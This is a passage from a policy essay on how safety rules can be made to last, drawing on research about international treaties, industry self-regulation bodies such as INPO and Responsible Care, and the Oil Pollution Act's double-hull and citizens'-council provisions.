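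Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference, and treaties negotiated in larger groups seemed to do worse.

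These results are discouraging for conventions that rely on reports and peer review, but they are less conclusive than they seem. Countries choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways unrelated to the treaty. A treaty will look more effective than it is if countries join mainly when they already intend to comply, and less effective if those with the worst problems join first. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract countries already inclined to comply and still change what they do.

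Poirier and Hoffman also say that some kinds of treaty may lack good studies. Nuclear accidents are so rare that even an excellent safety convention might show no measurable effect. The result for maritime treaties as a group doesn't show that port inspection fails, because the group covers more than ship safety. The finding about enforcement is probably the most useful for treaty drafters, because it agrees with the contrast between port inspection and peer review.

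Hoffman reports that effects were largest when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty, much smaller from ratification and absent from its entry into force. The researchers think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. If so, much of a treaty's benefit could come early, which is a concern when the rules need to work for decades.

### Who leaves, and which organisations die

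Countries rarely withdraw from international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. Governments carried out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and about half of the countries that left eventually rejoined. The United States, for example, has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice, and its third exit takes effect at the end of 2026.

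Most exits did not set off others, but the departure of a powerful country made further exits more likely. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more countries followed within five years. In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, although only a handful are formal organisations it belongs to.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 218 (39 per cent) of the 561 international organisations created since 1815 had ended (cited in Debre and Dijkstra, 2020, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*). About a fifth of the 218 became inactive. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, but most organisations have no expiry date.

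As with American agencies, an organisation's work may continue after it closes. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (2023) examined 26 major organisations that had closed and found that legal arrangements or assets continued elsewhere in 21 cases.

Debre and Dijkstra followed a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. Half had ended, merged or given way to a successor by the age of about 65, much longer than the 19 years or so implied by the figures for American agencies. They then tested which features went with survival, allowing for factors such as disputes between members and economic decline. Withdrawal and amendment clauses made no clear difference to whether an organisation died. In the model for 1945 to 2014, however, organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had a risk of death about 89 per cent lower than smaller ones (the coefficient is −2.22, and e to the power of −2.22 is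 0.11), with a wide plausible range of about 41 to 98 per cent lower.

A large staff may protect an organisation by finding it new tasks and allies. But powerful countries also give more staff to organisations they already want to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra do not claim to separate the two explanations. The data may also exaggerate the effect. Staff numbers were missing mostly for organisations that had failed, and Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. Some failed organisations may therefore count as small only because nobody kept good records of them.

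In *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of closure, while Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect from the outside pressures they measured. Perhaps a world war can close almost any organisation, while a large staff helps one survive ordinary bad years.

### Do vague treaties last because they cost little?

The nuclear safety convention seems to fit this idea. It has lasted thirty years, surely in part because no government has had to close a reactor because of it. The International Whaling Commission seems to support the idea as an opposite case. Its members agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, and Canada, Iceland and Japan all eventually left, though Iceland came back.

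The wider evidence does not support the idea as a general rule. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that countries were no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than other organisations. Debre and Dijkstra found no clear link between how precise an organisation's treaty is and whether the organisation survives. SOLAS has detailed and expensive requirements, down to the equipment in a lifeboat, yet almost every shipping nation belongs to it.

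These results could partly reflect who joins. Governments may accept tough enforcement only where they expect to comply. If so, adding it to an unpopular treaty would still drive members away. What members get in return may better explain why whaling and shipping differ. A shipowner who pays for lifeboats wants competitors to pay for them too, and needs the certificates to enter foreign ports. A whaling country gained little from the ban by staying in the treaty.

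Vague wording can help a treaty stay in force, but a treaty can last without it. If, to keep countries from leaving, drafters remove every demanding obligation, the treaty may have nothing left to enforce.

### Choosing the clauses

A longer exit notice is probably worth asking for. With one year's notice, a president who serves four years can complete an exit begun at any time in the first three. With two years' notice, an election would come before any exit begun in the second half of the term took effect, and with four years' notice, an election would come before any exit took effect. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that long notice attracts members rather than deterring them, because it protects them from sudden desertion by others. A government can still stop cooperating or paying during the notice period, so the clause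 does little more than allow time for a change of mind.

Tacit acceptance suits technical requirements that need regular updates. Governments should settle expensive or disputed questions in the original treaty, while the disaster is recent, because the shipping talks show how hard it is to add them later. They should also set the threshold for blocking an amendment carefully. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage, so they and a few others could block a SOLAS amendment. In an industry based mainly in two countries, allowing objectors with half the industry to block an amendment could give each country a veto.

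Inspection works best at a place the regulated company has to visit, such as a port for ships. Foreign inspectors can enter a nuclear reactor site only with the host government's consent. For reactors and other fixed plants, the treaty could require regular visits by foreign inspectors and publication of their reports within, say, 90 days. It could also let importing countries check the plants' products.

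Trade restrictions on countries outside a treaty give them a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members, and every UN member has since joined. Such a restriction should cover only the dangerous product or service, so that members can defend it as a safety measure. It will be less effective against a country large enough to retaliate.

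The treaty should also create a permanent secretariat with enough staff to analyse accidents and prepare amendments as well as organise meetings. Fifty people is a reasonable minimum, though the evidence for it is imperfect. Members could limit each country's share of the budget to 10 per cent, so that one country's exit would not force the secretariat to dismiss a quarter of its staff.

Each country should write the main safety duties into its own statute, in full, without making them depend on treaty membership. A president who leaves the treaty would still need the legislature to repeal the duties.

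## Relying on the industry to police itself

Statutes, agencies and treaties depend on governments, which may lose interest, while a self-regulatory body depends on the industry. No president can dismiss its head and no legislature votes on its budget, so it may appeal to drafters who expect governments to be hostile to the rules. But the companies would be enforcing rules they might prefer not to have.

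### Why competitors cooperate, and why they cheat

An accident at one company can stop work across the industry. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for about five months, even for companies with clean records. Nuclear operators feared something similar after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, and one industry leader later said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

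Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this effect in the American chemical industry by tracking the share prices of other chemical companies for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. An average accident cost companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value until December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. After that, the average loss rose to about 1.1 per cent, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion.

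Companies also hope to prevent stricter laws. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

Each company would prefer the others to pay for safety. Suppose an industry has 50 equal companies, and $10 million of safety spending by any one of them saves the industry $20 million in expected losses. The company that spends the money gets back only its own share of the saving, $0.4 million, so it is $9.6 million worse off. It will spend the money only if it would otherwise lose more than $9.6 million, for example through a penalty. With five companies, the share is $4 million and the penalty needs to exceed only $6 million.

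Industry self-regulation has a free-rider problem. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two related problems. Companies with poor records may join a program to improve their image (adverse selection), and members may do less than they promised if nobody can see what they do (moral hazard).

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

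In 1979, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards of excellence. The industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Every company licensed to build or run an American nuclear power plant has belonged to it continuously. INPO now has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues, according to its own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

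INPO's inspectors include engineers and managers on loan from other plants. A full review takes 18 to 25 people, who watch crews at work, test them in a simulator and examine maintenance, training and management. They compare the plant with the industry's best practice, which is often stricter than the law. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and gives the results to the company's chief executive.

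The public does not see the grades that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives nuclear plants, but chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who understand the grade and could lose money if the plant has an accident. If the company doesn't improve, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership in INPO.

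A bad grade can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities. A company can't easily avoid this by switching insurers, because this one covers essentially all American nuclear utility property, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a plant or shut it down. If the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own oversight body, finds that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. INPO spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its management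 was failing, and the chairman and president both left the next year. Pressure from other companies seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing?

American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 they produced about 56 per cent of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and in 2000 about 88 per cent. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO reports that radiation doses to workers and industrial accident rates are now near record lows, although automatic shutdowns rose for a time in late 2023 and early 2024.

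In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) gives INPO much of the credit for the improvement in safety. The book's more than a hundred interviews are good evidence of how INPO put pressure on companies, but they are less useful for separating its effect from other changes after 1979. The NRC tightened its own rules, operators gained experience and some troubled plants closed. Financial incentives also mattered. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that when states opened electricity markets to competition and larger companies bought up reactors, operating efficiency rose by about 10 per cent, mainly because shutdowns became rarer and shorter.

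Every American plant belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members in the United States. Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

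INPO probably deserves substantial credit for better training and day-to-day operation, because its inspectors know what to look for in those areas and the improvements coincided with its work. But nobody can say what share of the improvement it caused.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in the mid-1980s. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. By 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

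The American version had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it did not require members to reduce their pollution by a specific amount. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

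King and Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies took part in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox added up each plant's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

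Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, which fits Lenox's concern about adverse selection. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

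Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so Responsible Care would have looked like a great success if its members had not been compared with non-members. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, still publishes figures that need this kind of comparison, such as a 45 per cent fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017.

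The results for accidents are more encouraging. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined nearly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. One method implied that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. Another implied 0.66 per 100, which would be a fall of about 15 per cent from the same starting point. In a separate analysis, they found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

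The gap between the two accident estimates makes the size of the effect uncertain. Still, it makes sense that members would work harder to prevent accidents than to reduce routine pollution, because an explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry, while few people notice a small leak that continues for years.

Barnett and King found another benefit, though mainly for shareholders. Once Responsible Care began, an average accident had almost no effect on other chemical companies' share prices. The effect shrank because investors stopped treating accidents at member companies as bad news for the whole industry. Barnett and King think plant tours and better communication reassured people. If so, the programme reduced the harm from a bad reputation without reducing pollution, which gave members less reason to improve.

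### Did outside certification help?

*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported the association's defence of the programme. By then, the association had begun requiring outside checks on members' security. From 2005 it required independent auditors to certify members under the programme as a whole. This seemed to answer the main criticism, and King believes his work with Lenox helped bring it about.

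Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable average effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Because accidents are rare, the accident study could have missed a small improvement. This is less of a concern for emissions, which plants report every year.

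One likely reason is that the auditors certify a management system. A plant can have good records, a trained safety manager and a written plan for reducing pollution, and still pollute as much as before. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has little reason to be the strictest one available.

### Reactors abroad and oil rigs

In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, nuclear operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It uses a method similar to that of INPO, which runs one of WANO's four regional centres. Engineers from other countries visit a plant and report privately to its operator. This gives them access to plants, whereas the post-Chernobyl conventions do not provide for inspectors.

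The owner of the Fukushima plant was a WANO member, but WANO's reviews concentrated on daily operation and paid little attention to whether a plant could withstand a huge tsunami. After the accident, members agreed to more frequent reviews that also covered emergency planning and some aspects of design. WANO still depends on national regulators to force changes, and some of them are weak. INPO also reports that American export controls have limited the information it can share with WANO.

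After Deepwater Horizon, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute modelled on INPO. It warned against putting the institute inside the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group. In 2011, the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the API.

The centre shares lessons from accidents and sets standards for auditors who check members' safety management systems. The federal offshore regulator requires such audits and later approved the centre to accredit the auditors, which gives its work some legal weight. But the centre doesn't grade rigs as INPO grades reactors, and many offshore companies are not members. Its annual reports combine members' results, so outsiders can't tell which companies are improving or whether members do better than non-members.

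### What separates success from failure

Five conditions seem to matter.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | WANO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure to an accident | Strong | Strong after Bhopal, then weaker | Strong, but varies by country | Strong in 2010, probably weaker now |
| Few members | 22 | About 160 | More than 100, in over 30 countries | Only part of the industry |
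| Inspection by outsiders | Staff from other companies | None required | Staff from other companies and countries | Auditors hired by the company |
| A real penalty | Higher premiums, pressure on executives | Expulsion, never used | Mostly embarrassment | Little beyond losing membership |
| A regulator able to step in | The NRC | Existed, but did not enforce the codes | Depends on the country | The federal offshore regulator |

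INPO meets all five, so its success can't show which are necessary. Responsible Care's members had strong shared exposure after Bhopal, but they still reduced pollution no faster than non-members. The program's 2005 reform added outside inspection, with little visible benefit. Inspection seems to need a penalty for poor results, such as the higher insurance premiums a plant pays after a bad INPO grade.

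The number of members probably matters less. A small group can watch its members more easily, and each has more to gain from a safer industry, but a few powerful companies might agree to go easy on one another. INPO's inspectors are industry employees, which gives them expertise. But many return to companies that other inspectors will later grade, so some may avoid making enemies.

Of the conditions that self-regulation depends on, the regulator may be the one a drafter can influence most. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, to discipline their members. King and Lenox note that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has twice shown its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in one case ordered a shutdown.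 Competition law limits the penalties that companies can impose on each other, but a statute can relax those limits for safety purposes.

Such a regulator does not have to be perfect. The Project on Government Oversight complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the NRC had left some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years, yet INPO was putting pressure on plants throughout that time. But a regulator would pose little threat if companies no longer expected it to shut anything down.

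### The price of secrecy

INPO's grades are secret, which makes it hard for the public to hold either INPO or the plants to account. INPO argues that secrecy encourages candor. A shift supervisor may admit to another engineer that the crew often skips a test, but probably wouldn't if the admission could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO also argues that companies facing publicity would aim only to meet the legal minimum.

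The argument about candour is fairly strong, because INPO has no legal power to make people talk. But the regulator can become secretive too. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In one case, three plants had incorrectly set a type of pressure relief valve. Operators learned of the problem, but people living near the plants received no public notice that it might be widespread. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

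Since August 1990, the NRC's inspectors have had to read INPO's evaluations, but they may not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. If a report reveals a danger, the NRC can ask the company how it is responding and investigate for itself. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it protects candid conversations while keeping the regulator informed.

A drafter could go further and require the body to publish each plant's grade after, say, five years. Interviews and detailed findings would stay private, but the public could check whether low grades had led to improvements. Companies might press for more lenient grades if they knew the public would eventually see them, so the regulator should compare the grades with its own inspections.

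### Do these bodies outlast governments?

INPO has operated for 47 years, during which the presidency has changed parties seven times. Responsible Care has lasted 37 years in the United States. Both are famous partly because they survived, so their ages can't be compared fairly with the survival rates of government agencies. Still, an industry body avoids the political threats that most often weaken agencies, though its own members can weaken it. INPO's board, which approves the dues every year, consists mostly of executives from the companies INPO inspects.

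Responsible Care also shows why a programme's survival does not prove that it works. Members have good reason to keep a programme that improves their reputation and demands little of them.

Erosion is harder to spot in a private body. In 2021 INPO introduced smaller visits midway between full reviews, with a basic team of four and more people for plants that need them. This may sensibly focus effort on the weakest plants, or it may be an early sign of complacency. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they don't see the grades.

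An industry body can also weaken the regulator that backs it up. The NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then reduced them to between three and six a year in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. The decision was understandable, since INPO's evaluations were more thorough. But if a regulator stops inspecting and the industry body later becomes lax, nobody is left to notice. The statute should require the regulator to keep inspecting, whatever the industry does.

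Political control can also reach INPO, the industry body, through the NRC. President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. A president who makes the NRC reluctant to close plants also reduces INPO's influence.

### When the fear fades

Public alarm helps create these bodies, but it doesn't last. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that nuclear safety culture grew out of protest movements and the scrutiny that followed the accident, and that Congress turned against that culture in the 1990s. Yet INPO kept inspecting and reactors kept becoming more reliable, perhaps partly because its members' shared exposure no longer depended on public opinion.

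Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, all reactor owners must contribute if damage exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that the industry set up INPO because of this rule, but that is doubtful. In 1979 each owner's share was limited to $5 million per reactor, and the threat of a general shutdown was surely more frightening. Congress has since raised the limit, which is now more than $150 million, so owners today have a large financial interest in the safety of other companies' reactors, even when nuclear power is out of the news.

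Another industry could copy this arrangement. Suppose ten companies handle a dangerous chemical and each must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident causes $2 billion of damage, the responsible company's insurance pays the first $500 million and all ten companies split the rest, at $150 million each. The law should index these amounts to inflation. It should also let insurers see inspection results, so that they can charge companies with poor results more.

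When companies pool liability for accidents, the one that causes an accident pays only part of the damage and may take less care. Fines and higher premiums can restore some of its incentive to be careful. The companies would also share an interest in playing down an accident, so the regulator should investigate it and decide how much they owe.

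## Giving firms and citizens a reason to defend the rule

Reactor owners care about each other's safety partly because they would share the bill for an accident. Some political scientists think financial stakes like this explain a rule's durability better than its legal form does. In their view, veto points and fixed terms matter less than who would lose out if the rule ended and whether those people are organised enough to defend it.

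### How a reform can change its own politics

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik followed several American reforms after they passed, including airline deregulation and changes to taxes and farm subsidies. The reforms were meant to serve the general public, often at the expense of organised groups. He counts a reform as sustained only if its core principles still guide how it changes. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman notes that most of the reforms had weakened, some through what Patashnik calls smothering, where the original law remains law but newer policies defeat its purpose.

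Airline deregulation lasted. The Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares had protected established carriers from competition. The 1978 deregulation law ended that control and set a closing date for the board, so carriers would soon have no agency to ask for protection. Some old carriers merged or went bankrupt, and new ones entered the market. Airlines also invested in hub airports, where passengers change planes, and in computer reservation systems. The Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation* links both to the reform. Going back to the old system would then have meant writing off much of what the airlines had built.

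The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, eroded as Congress added new loopholes. The act left the procedure for passing tax bills unchanged, so lobbyists could keep asking for them. The coalition behind it, of Republicans who wanted lower rates and Democrats who wanted fewer loopholes, fell apart. George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president. Few taxpayers had made investments that would lose value when a loophole came back, so few had a reason to object.

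Patashnik's explanation fits both cases, but so does the simpler explanation that tax breaks are easier to bring back than airline regulation. Bringing back the regulation would have required a new law and probably a new agency, while a tax break needs only a few lines in a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway.

The government purchasing reforms of the 1990s had mixed results. They closed a forum where losing bidders for computer contracts could protest, and brought in new suppliers who had reason to support the changes. But the old interest groups remained, and members of Congress could still gain more from exposing a scandal than from defending flexible purchasing. Kelman, who helped lead the reforms, agrees that the results were mixed.

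### Why many reforms win no supporters

A reform can also spread its benefits too thinly to attract defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer give the example of Model Cities, a 1960s programme intended to concentrate aid on a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money. No city received enough to make the programme worth fighting for, and the government folded it into another a few years later. A safety law that divides a small training budget among every fire service in the country could fail for the same reason.

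A rule can also lack defenders when its benefits are delayed. Workers began paying Social Security tax in 1937, but regular pensions were not due until 1942. Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940, yet in the mid-1940s the programme's supporters still worried that it would not survive. Congress made the pensions more generous in 1950, and the programme later became enormously popular.

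Some laws create their own opponents. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug cover to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged richer pensioners up to $800 extra to help pay for it. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the maximum. Support collapsed, even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. Jacobs and Weaver call this kind of process self-undermining feedback in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), and note that most research had focused on laws that build support.

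*Unraveling from Within?* (Oberlander and Weaver 2015) used the same idea to explain why support for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, was still shaky after five years. The law has survived since then, but Patashnik pointed out in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the popular ban on charging sick people more remained while Congress repealed several measures that economists had considered most important for controlling costs. This should worry anyone drafting a safety law, because the parts that prevent accidents may not be the popular ones.

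Companies may also defend a weak version of a rule. Patashnik and Zelizer found little sign that the Dodd-Frank Act had fundamentally changed how banks worked. They thought the banks preferred a diluted law to full repeal or full enforcement, because it would let them take profitable risks while still appearing supervised.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

A rule may last because it is legally hard to change, because nobody tries to change it, or because people fight to keep it. Freitas-Groff found that state policies lasted for decades without gaining support, which favours the second explanation, at least for policies that no industry was constantly trying to weaken.

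If legal form matters most, rules that a minister can withdraw alone should disappear faster than similar rules in statutes, whatever companies have spent on compliance. If neglect matters most, a rule should be in danger whenever something puts it back in the news. If financial stakes matter most, a rule should be safest just after companies have paid for new equipment, and less safe when that equipment needs replacing. Companies that have bought the equipment should also lobby against relaxing the rule, while those that haven't should lobby to relax it.

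American limits on mercury from coal power plants offer a rough test. EPA adopted them around the start of 2012, and power companies spent about $18 billion to comply. In 2018, while the Trump administration was reconsidering the legal basis for the limits, the companies' trade association asked it to keep the limits. One reason was that the companies hoped to recover the cost from their customers, which would be harder to justify if the law no longer required the equipment. The administration kept the limits. In 2024 the Biden administration tightened them, and a year later EPA proposed to undo the tightening but keep the earlier limits, which the companies had already paid to meet.

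The financial explanation predicts this pattern, and legal form doesn't explain it well, since both sets of limits were regulations under the same statute. But the newer limits also came from the president's immediate predecessor, which may have been reason enough to attack them. A better test would take a single rule and compare companies that had to comply before a change of government with those that had to comply after.

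### Why safety rules are a hard case

Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that he and Kent Weaver see a warning sign when a policy spreads its benefits thinly over many people and imposes large short-term losses on a few. Most safety rules do both. Suppose a rule costs 20 companies $5 million a year each and is worth $30 a year to each of 5 million people living near their plants. The benefits come to $150 million a year and the costs to $100 million, so the rule is worth having. But each company can afford a lobbyist to fight it, and hardly any resident would spend an afternoon defending a benefit of $30 a year.

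The residents also can't see the benefit they get from the rule. Suppose it halves the yearly chance of a major accident from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without an accident rises from 60 per cent (0.95 to the power of ten) to 78 per cent (0.975 to the power of ten). Ten quiet years are likely either way, so voters can learn very little from them about whether the rule works. An opponent can even cite them as proof that the rule is unnecessary.

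Some laws with scattered benefits last. Patashnik and Zelizer cite the Clean Air Act as an example, and say that the ones that last usually do so by changing institutions or by giving service providers an income worth protecting. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 did some of both.

### Double hulls

The Exxon Valdez had a single hull, so when rocks tore the hull, they also opened the cargo tanks. A double hull leaves an empty space between the sea and the oil. The Oil Pollution Act required one on tankers ordered after June 1990 and gave existing single-hulled tankers retirement dates based on their size and age. For those of at least 30,000 gross tons, the age limit was 28 years in 1995 and fell by a year annually to 23 in 2000. A large tanker built in 1986, as the Exxon Valdez was, could therefore keep trading until 2009. Most remaining single-hulled tankers had to stop trading by 2010, and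 the last exceptions ended in 2015.

Suppose a rule requires double hulls, which add $10 million to the price of a ship. Before ordering a ship, the owner would be glad to see the rule repealed. Afterwards, the owner has a reason to defend it, because repeal would not bring the $10 million back and would let competitors run cheaper ships.

The phase-out also divided the opposition. In any one year, only the owners of the oldest ships faced an immediate bill, and a growing number of the other owners had already paid. By contrast, Congress gave all the railways the same deadline to install automatic braking, and when most were about to miss it, Congress postponed it for everyone.

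Maritrans, an American barge company, had reasons both to oppose the phase-out and to support it. It sued the government, arguing that the phase-out took its single-hulled barges without compensation, and lost its appeal in 2003. By then it had patented a way to rebuild single-hulled barges with double hulls, so it stood to gain when competitors' older vessels retired. Other owners looked for loopholes, such as having a ship remeasured to put it in a smaller class with a later retirement date. Congress blocked this in 1997 by fixing the tonnage used to set each ship's retirement date.

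It is hard to say how much the owners' investments protected the rule. The final version of the act passed both houses without a vote against it, which may also have helped. *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration* (Patashnik, 2020) cites research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that partisanship and recency are the main drivers of attempts at repeal. Foreign rules also mattered. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization adopted its own requirement for double hulls or equivalent designs, and governments sped up the phase-out of single-hull tankers after two tankers broke up off the coasts of France and Spain. Owners of old ships then had fewer places to send them and less to gain from a change in American law.

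Sunk costs protect rules that require equipment better than rules that require routines. An owner who has bought a double hull saves little if the rule is repealed, but one who pays for regular drills saves money as soon as the duty ends. Owners may also resist better alternatives to the equipment they have bought. The American law requires double hulls, while the international rules also allow other designs that protect the sea equally well.

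The act also created customers for other businesses. Tanker owners must arrange in advance for a contractor to clean up a worst-case spill, so clean-up companies earn money even in years without one. Owners must also prove that they could pay for a spill. When the traditional shipping insurers refused to provide these guarantees in the mid-1990s, new companies formed to sell them. All these businesses would lose income if Congress dropped the requirements, and they are much easier to organise than people who might one day live near a spill.

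### Citizens' councils in Alaska

In the act, Congress blamed the Exxon Valdez spill partly on complacency. It sought to remedy this by involving local people, following the example of an oil terminal at Sullom Voe in Shetland. The act provides for two citizens' advisory councils, one for Prince William Sound, where the tanker ran aground, and one for Cook Inlet, near Anchorage. Their members represent local towns, Alaska Native groups, fishing, tourism and environmental organisations. The councils review spill plans, commission research and advise companies and regulators, but cannot give orders.

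The oil industry pays for both councils. Alyeska, which runs the Trans-Alaska pipeline and its terminal at Valdez, funds the Prince William Sound council under a contract that lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline. The payments started at about $2 million a year and have roughly doubled since, about enough to keep up with inflation.

A watchdog that depends on the company it watches has a conflict of interest. The contract guarantees the council's independence, but the act probably protects it better. If Alyeska ended the contract, the law would still provide for a council at the industry's expense, so the company would gain little.

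The council's most useful example for drafters is its campaign to keep tug escorts for tankers. The 1990 act required two tugs to escort loaded single-hulled tankers through Prince William Sound, but it did not require them for double-hulled tankers. As the old ships retired, the federal escort duty would have disappeared without a vote to end it, and few people outside the region would have noticed in time. In October 2010, after the council's campaign, Congress extended the requirement to double-hulled tankers.

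Both councils are still active. In 2023 the Prince William Sound council published an outside expert's study of the Valdez terminal, prompted partly by workers' complaints. The study found serious weaknesses in how the terminal managed safety.

The model may be hard to apply elsewhere. Many people around the sound remember the spill, fishing families lost income because of it, and one company runs the pipeline and the terminal. A rule about a product sold nationwide has no local community like Valdez to defend it, although a council of workers or professional users might do a similar job.

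### Liability limits that nobody updated

The Oil Pollution Act also limits what a company owes for damage such as lost fishing income, unless the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. For an offshore platform, the limit was $75 million, and the company also had to pay the full cost of cleanup. The act required the president to raise the limits at least every three years to keep up with inflation.

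Congress raised the liability limits for ships in 2006, to $1,900 a ton for double-hulled tankers and $3,000 for single-hulled ones, which gave owners another reason to prefer double hulls. But the limit for offshore platforms stayed at $75 million until the end of 2014. By the time Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, inflation had reduced the real value of that limit by about 40 per cent. BP agreed to pay more than the limit, but another company might have refused. Bills to raise the limit to $10 billion stalled in the Senate, where opponents argued that smaller drillers could not get enough insurance. Since 2023 the limit has been about $168 million, which roughly restores its 1990 value.

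The council's payments and the liability limit for platforms come from the same reform, but only the payments kept up with prices. The council negotiates its own funding and would notice a shortfall. A higher limit would have benefited the victims of future spills, whom nobody could yet identify. Drafters can avoid relying on future victims to defend the limit by indexing it to prices, so that the agency only has to publish the new figure.

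### Checking a draft for future defenders

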